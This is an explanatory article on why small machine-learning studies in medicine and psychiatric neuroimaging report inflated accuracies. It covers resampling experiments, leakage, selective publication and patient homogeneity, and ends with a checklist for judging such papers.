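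Smaller studies do not always report higher accuracy. In *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data*, the correlation between sample size and accuracy was −0.32 across all disorders but 0.02 for schizophrenia alone. *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection*, a meta-analysis of software that detects plaque in the neck arteries, found the opposite, with a c-statistic of 0.97 in samples of at least 200 and 0.91 in smaller ones. Study quality was a better warning sign in that meta-analysis, as the c-statistic was 0.86 in the five studies with a low risk of bias and 0.95 in the others.

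### Cutting one large study into small ones

Flint and colleagues took 1,868 of the competition's participants, half of them with depression. Each scan gave 58,255 features, one for each small block of brain tissue. A linear support vector machine trained on most of these people had an accuracy of 61%. The researchers then imitated small studies by drawing random groups of 4 to 150 people, 1,000 groups at each size, in three experiments:

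- **Whole sample.** Each small group served for both training and testing, through leave-one-out cross-validation.
- **Training size.** Each small group served only for training, and 300 other people for testing.
- **Test size.** One classifier, trained on 1,254 people, was the same throughout, and only the test group was small.

The table compares the results with the standard deviation that the binomial formula predicts for a true accuracy of 61%:

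| Experiment | Group size | Range of accuracy | Standard deviation | Binomial prediction | Share at 70% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole sample | 20 | 10–95% | 15 points | 11 points | 13% |
| Whole sample | 100 | 35–81% | 6 points | 5 points | 2% |
| Training size | 20 | 32–69% | 7.1 points | 2.8 points | – |
| Training size | 100 | 51–70% | 3.0 points | 2.8 points | – |
| Test size | 20 | 35–95% | 10 points | 11 points | 30% |
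| Test size | 100 | 51–79% | 4 points | 5 points | 13% |

The paper's abstract highlights accuracies of up to 95% with 20 people. That was the best of 1,000 groups, and the worst was 10%. (For groups of 100, the abstract gives a maximum of 75%, but the results section gives 81%.)

In the test-size experiment, the spread is close to what the binomial formula predicts. It is slightly too small for groups of 100 because Flint and colleagues drew all the test groups from the same pool of 300 people, so large groups overlapped. Correcting for this lowers the prediction from 4.9 to 4.0 points, which matches the reported spread. The last column fits less well. The formula predicts that 28% of groups of 20 would reach 70% accuracy, close to the reported 30%, but that only 4% of groups of 100 would, compared with the reported 13%. The likely cause is the pool. If the classifier happened to be right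 for 65% or 66% of those 300 people, about 13% of groups of 100 would reach 70%, and the range of 51% to 79% is centred on 65%. So even a test set of 300 may have overstated the classifier's accuracy by 4 or 5 points.

The whole-sample results vary more than the binomial formula predicts because the classifiers also differed from group to group. Combining the binomial spread with the spread from the training-size experiment gives about 13 points for groups of 20 and 5.7 for groups of 100, compared with the observed 15 and 6. The remaining difference probably arises because leave-one-out test results are not independent.

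Flint and colleagues repeated the analysis with 48 other combinations of classifier and feature processing, and with a dummy classifier that ignored the scans. The same pattern appeared each time, as expected if it comes from the small number of test cases rather than from something about brains.

### Why training size hardly mattered

The best classifier trained on 20 people scored 69%, and the best trained on 100 scored 70%. Flint and colleagues saw no improvement beyond about 30 training cases. They conclude that small test sets, not small training sets, cause the misleading results, and that researchers should not discard a model just because they trained it on few people.

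Training size did affect the worst result, which rose from 32% with 20 training cases to 51% with 100, so a team with 20 cases ran a real risk of getting a useless classifier. The small training set also explains why, in the table, fewer results reached 70% in leave-one-out with 20 people than in the test-size experiment, even though the leave-one-out results varied more. Their average must have been lower, probably in the low fifties.

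Thirty scans were nearly as good as 1,254, which is still surprising with 58,255 features. If the features were independent, the two-class model used earlier would predict a large gain from the extra scans. But neighbouring parts of the brain vary together, and the classifier may have relied on something as simple as the overall amount of grey matter. Raudys's nearest-average rule also needed only a few examples in a similar case. The signal was also weak, so more scans could add little once the classifier had found it.

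Flint and colleagues' advice about large test sets applies generally, but their finding about small training sets may not hold for tasks with a stronger or more complicated signal. In simulations by Vabalas and colleagues with ten informative features, accuracy kept rising until there were about 700 examples. Flint and colleagues also did not examine the reliability of predicted risks, for which the hospital needs 2,000 patients.

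### Leakage, luck or different patients

Chance raises accuracy in some studies and lowers it in others, so if every small study were published, these errors would roughly cancel out and small studies would not look better on average. If they do look better, something must be raising the low results or removing them. The main candidates are leakage, selective publication of lucky results, and patients who are more alike in small studies than in large ones.

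All three can produce a negative correlation between sample size and accuracy, so the correlation cannot settle the matter. They differ in what should happen when someone re-examines a small study with a high accuracy:

| Explanation | Same data, leak removed | New patients chosen the same way | New, more varied patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leakage | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Luck and selective publication | Stays high | Falls | Falls |
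| Patients who are more alike | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |

Most published retests use patients from another clinic, which is the last column, where all three explanations predict a fall.

Kapoor and Narayanan's running survey of leakage had listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields by mid-2024, according to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026). A recent review of ADHD studies, *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, found that most had fewer than 100 participants and that researchers often selected features before splitting the data. One deep-learning study of depression reported 92% accuracy after selecting features on the whole dataset, including the test cases.

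Some leaks inflate accuracy more than others. Roth ran correct and leaky versions of the same analyses on up to 2,047 public datasets. Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised the c-statistic by an average of 0.045, but this effect vanished by 5,000 examples. Scaling the features on all the data, which textbooks often warn against, changed it by no more than 0.005. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, found a similar pattern on eight datasets. Selecting features with the test labels added 0.019 to the c-statistic, and copying a fifth of the test cases into the training set added 0.015, but scaling added nothing. The largest average gain, 0.024, came from replacing a meaningless category with the average outcome of its members, including test cases. This added 0.059 when each category had about two members and 0.006 when it had 50.

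These gains are much too small to turn 61% into 80% or 90%. But Roth's median dataset had about 1,900 rows and 18 features, and leakage can inflate accuracy far more in a study with 80 people and thousands of features, as the noise simulations of Vabalas and colleagues showed. In such a study, it could account for the whole gap. Direct comparisons of published studies also suggest that leakage inflates accuracy, but they are weak evidence. In *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), studies with more leakage reported accuracies 6% to 24% higher, but only five studies had little leakage, and those five may have differed from the rest in other ways.

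**Selective publication** of lucky results can inflate reported accuracy even when every analysis is correct. Suppose every classifier has a true accuracy of 61%, but only results of at least 70% are published. By the binomial formula, the published accuracy would average 74% for tests on 20 people and between 71% and 72% for tests on 100. Published accuracy would therefore fall as samples grew, even though the classifiers were equally good.

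By the same calculation, a classifier with a true accuracy of 61% would reach 80% in about 6% of tests on 20 people, but in fewer than one in 10,000 tests on 100 people. A properly measured 80% on 100 people therefore needs an explanation besides luck, such as patients who are easier to classify or a much better method. The competition makes a much better method unlikely.

Researchers often look for selective publication with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. Without selection, small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the large ones. In *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis*, the plot for schizophrenia and first-episode psychosis was significantly lopsided. Selective publication could explain this, but so could leakage or more uniform patients in the small studies. The problem is more serious in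 some fields than others. In *Machine Listening for OSA Diagnosis*, which covers software that detects sleep apnoea from sound, the pooled c-statistic hardly changed when the model assumed that up to 60% of studies had gone unpublished.

If small studies recruit more uniform patients, their high accuracies would be real but would apply only to similar patients. Schnack and Kahn (2016) argue in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders* that a small study can easily recruit similar patients who live near one clinic and meet strict criteria, while a large one has to relax its criteria and recruit more widely. Among the schizophrenia studies they examined, some small ones reached 90% accuracy or more. The highest accuracy fell steadily as studies grew beyond 50 people per group, and was below 70% in those with more than 150 per group.

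They use a simple model in which accuracy is again Φ(d/2), where d is the distance between the average scores of patients and controls, in standard deviations. Suppose there are two kinds of patient, who share a fraction f of the brain differences that reveal the illness. Training a classifier on one kind and testing it on the other multiplies d by f. Training and testing it on a mixture of both multiplies d by √((1 + f)/2). If f is one half, a classifier that is 85% accurate when trained and tested on one kind of patient would be about 70% accurate when tested on the other kind, and one trained and tested on the mixture would be about 82% accurate.

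Mixing therefore lowers accuracy much less than moving to a different group does. Even if the two kinds had nothing in common, an accuracy of 90% would fall only to 82% in the mixture. It would fall to 61% only if depression consisted of many illnesses with almost no shared effect on the brain. The model explains why a classifier fails at another clinic better than it explains why large studies find such low accuracy. *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* adds that brain measures and diagnoses are unreliable. But this should limit small studies as much as large ones, unless the large ones measure less carefully.

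Flint and colleagues drew their small groups at random from one large dataset, so the groups had not been recruited for their similarity. The analysis also had no obvious leak, yet some groups of 20 still produced accuracies of 80% and 90%. Luck alone can therefore produce such accuracies at that size. This doesn't prove that luck produced the high accuracies in the published studies, which did not recruit their patients at random from a large pool.

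Several of these explanations can easily apply to the same study. Winter, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *From multivariate methods to an AI ecosystem*, attribute high accuracy to both small test sets and uniform patients. A team might recruit clear-cut cases, select features using all of them, try several classifiers and submit the paper only because the result was good. For depression, luck and selection could account for many of the high accuracies reported from 20 or 30 people, but leakage or unusual patients are more likely explanations for those from 100 or more.

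### Correcting a whole field's results

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tried to recover the true learning curve of a field from its inflated results. They assume that a study with n people obtains an accuracy of

A + αn^β + ζ/√n + chance error,

where the first two terms are the power law for learning curves, written for accuracy instead of error, and A is the plateau. The third term is the inflation from overfitting to the test data. The chance error also shrinks with the square root of n, and a study appears in print only if its result exceeds a threshold. Saidi and colleagues estimate the threshold from the lowest published accuracies at each size, then look for the values that best reproduce the average and spread of the published results.

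The method worked well on simulated studies. For real ones, they compared the estimated ceiling A with later large studies:

| Task, from brain scans | Estimated ceiling | Later large study | Its sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The first two results agree with the estimates, though the one for schizophrenia is close to the upper limit. For autism, Saidi and colleagues suggest that the large study's model could be improved, but it is at least as likely that the correction was too small. The correction model has no term for patients becoming more varied, and it assumes that a single curve describes every method in a field. Its two biases are also hard to separate because both shrink at about the same rate. Three comparisons are too few to justify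 using it to correct an individual paper.

### How often studies justify their size

Few medical studies justify the number of patients they used. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* examined 119 logistic regression models published in July 2020. Nine papers gave a justification, and four of those relied on the rule of ten events per variable. The reviewers could calculate the minimum sample size for 94 models, using the formulas behind pmsampsize. Of these, 73% fell short, with a median deficit of 75 events.

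The median c-statistic was 0.84 in the studies that were large enough and 0.83 in those that weren't, so a reader can't spot an inadequate sample from its reported performance. The comparison is partly circular, because the reviewers had to use each paper's own c-statistic to calculate the sample size it needed. An inflated c-statistic lowers that number, so the true deficits are probably larger than calculated. Calibration would have been more revealing, but only nine papers reported a calibration slope, and all nine measured it on the training data, where an ordinary logistic regression has a slope of 1 however badly it overfits.

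Studies that use machine learning are often too small as well. Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model*, reviewed 36 cancer studies published in December 2022. Only one justified its sample size, using a learning curve. Seventeen reported enough information to calculate the minimum sample size for a regression, and five of those met it. The median shortfall was 302 events. When Tsegaye and colleagues replaced the reported c-statistics with the standard cautious assumption about model fit, only three were large enough. Most of the models were types such as random forests and boosted trees, which usually need more data than a regression.

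The same review found that the typical study built eight models, which gives plenty of opportunity to report one that did well by chance. It also found that seven studies reported using cross-validation to reduce overfitting, but cross-validation only measures performance and leaves the final model as overfitted as before.

In *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility of AI-based prediction*, Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2025) take the same view of medical AI generally. They say that most studies give no reason for their sample size and that many datasets are too small for training or testing. They add that sample size is relevant to at least three of the ten principles of good machine-learning practice issued by the American, British and Canadian regulators.

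### A checklist, applied to an invented paper

Suppose the hospital team finds a paper that predicts its complication with 92% accuracy. The study had 40 patients, 20 with the complication and 20 without, and 300 blood measurements from each. The team can ask:

1. **What would a useless rule score?** Here it would score 50%, but with only six complications among the 40 patients it would score 85%.
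2. **How many cases were in the test?** If the classifier was right for 37 of 40 patients, Wilson's interval is 80% to 97%, and cross-validation makes the real uncertainty larger. If the 92% means 11 out of 12 held-out patients, the interval is 65% to 99%.
3. **Are the cases independent?** Forty blood samples from ten patients would count as ten cases.
4. **Did the authors select features again in every training part?** If they first picked the ten best measurements using all 40 patients, cross-validation would show an accuracy of about 85% even if all 300 measurements were noise. Trying a few classifiers could supply the rest. A paper that doesn't say when it selected its features deserves no benefit of the doubt.
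5. **How many analyses did they try?** The number should include abandoned classifiers, outcome definitions and thresholds. A plan published before the study began is the best evidence.
6. **Could 40 patients have taught the classifier this much?** A linear rule can separate any 40 patients with just 39 features, so accuracy on the training set is worthless. In the two-class model with 300 independent features, a classifier trained on 40 patients has a true accuracy of 92% only if the best possible rule would reach almost 99%. Few medical outcomes are that predictable.
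7. **Who were the patients?** Severe cases and very healthy controls are easy to tell apart. If the two groups came from different wards or laboratory batches, the classifier may have learned that difference instead. The balance of the groups matters too. With a sensitivity and specificity of 92%, a positive prediction would be right 92% of the time in the study but 83% of the time at the hospital, where 30% of patients have the complication.
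8. **What have larger studies of the same question found?** If several hundred patients gave 65%, the small study needs a specific reason for doing better, such as a new kind of measurement.
9. **Has anyone tested the finished classifier on new patients?** If it got 92 of 100 right, the interval would be 85% to 96%. It is best to test one group chosen by the paper's own criteria and another of ordinary hospital patients. A fall in both suggests luck or leakage, and a fall only in the second suggests that the original patients were unusual.

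If the paper fails the fourth question, the team should disregard the 92%. If it passes the first eight, the measurements probably carry some information about the complication, and the classifier is worth testing on the hospital's own patients before anyone relies on it.
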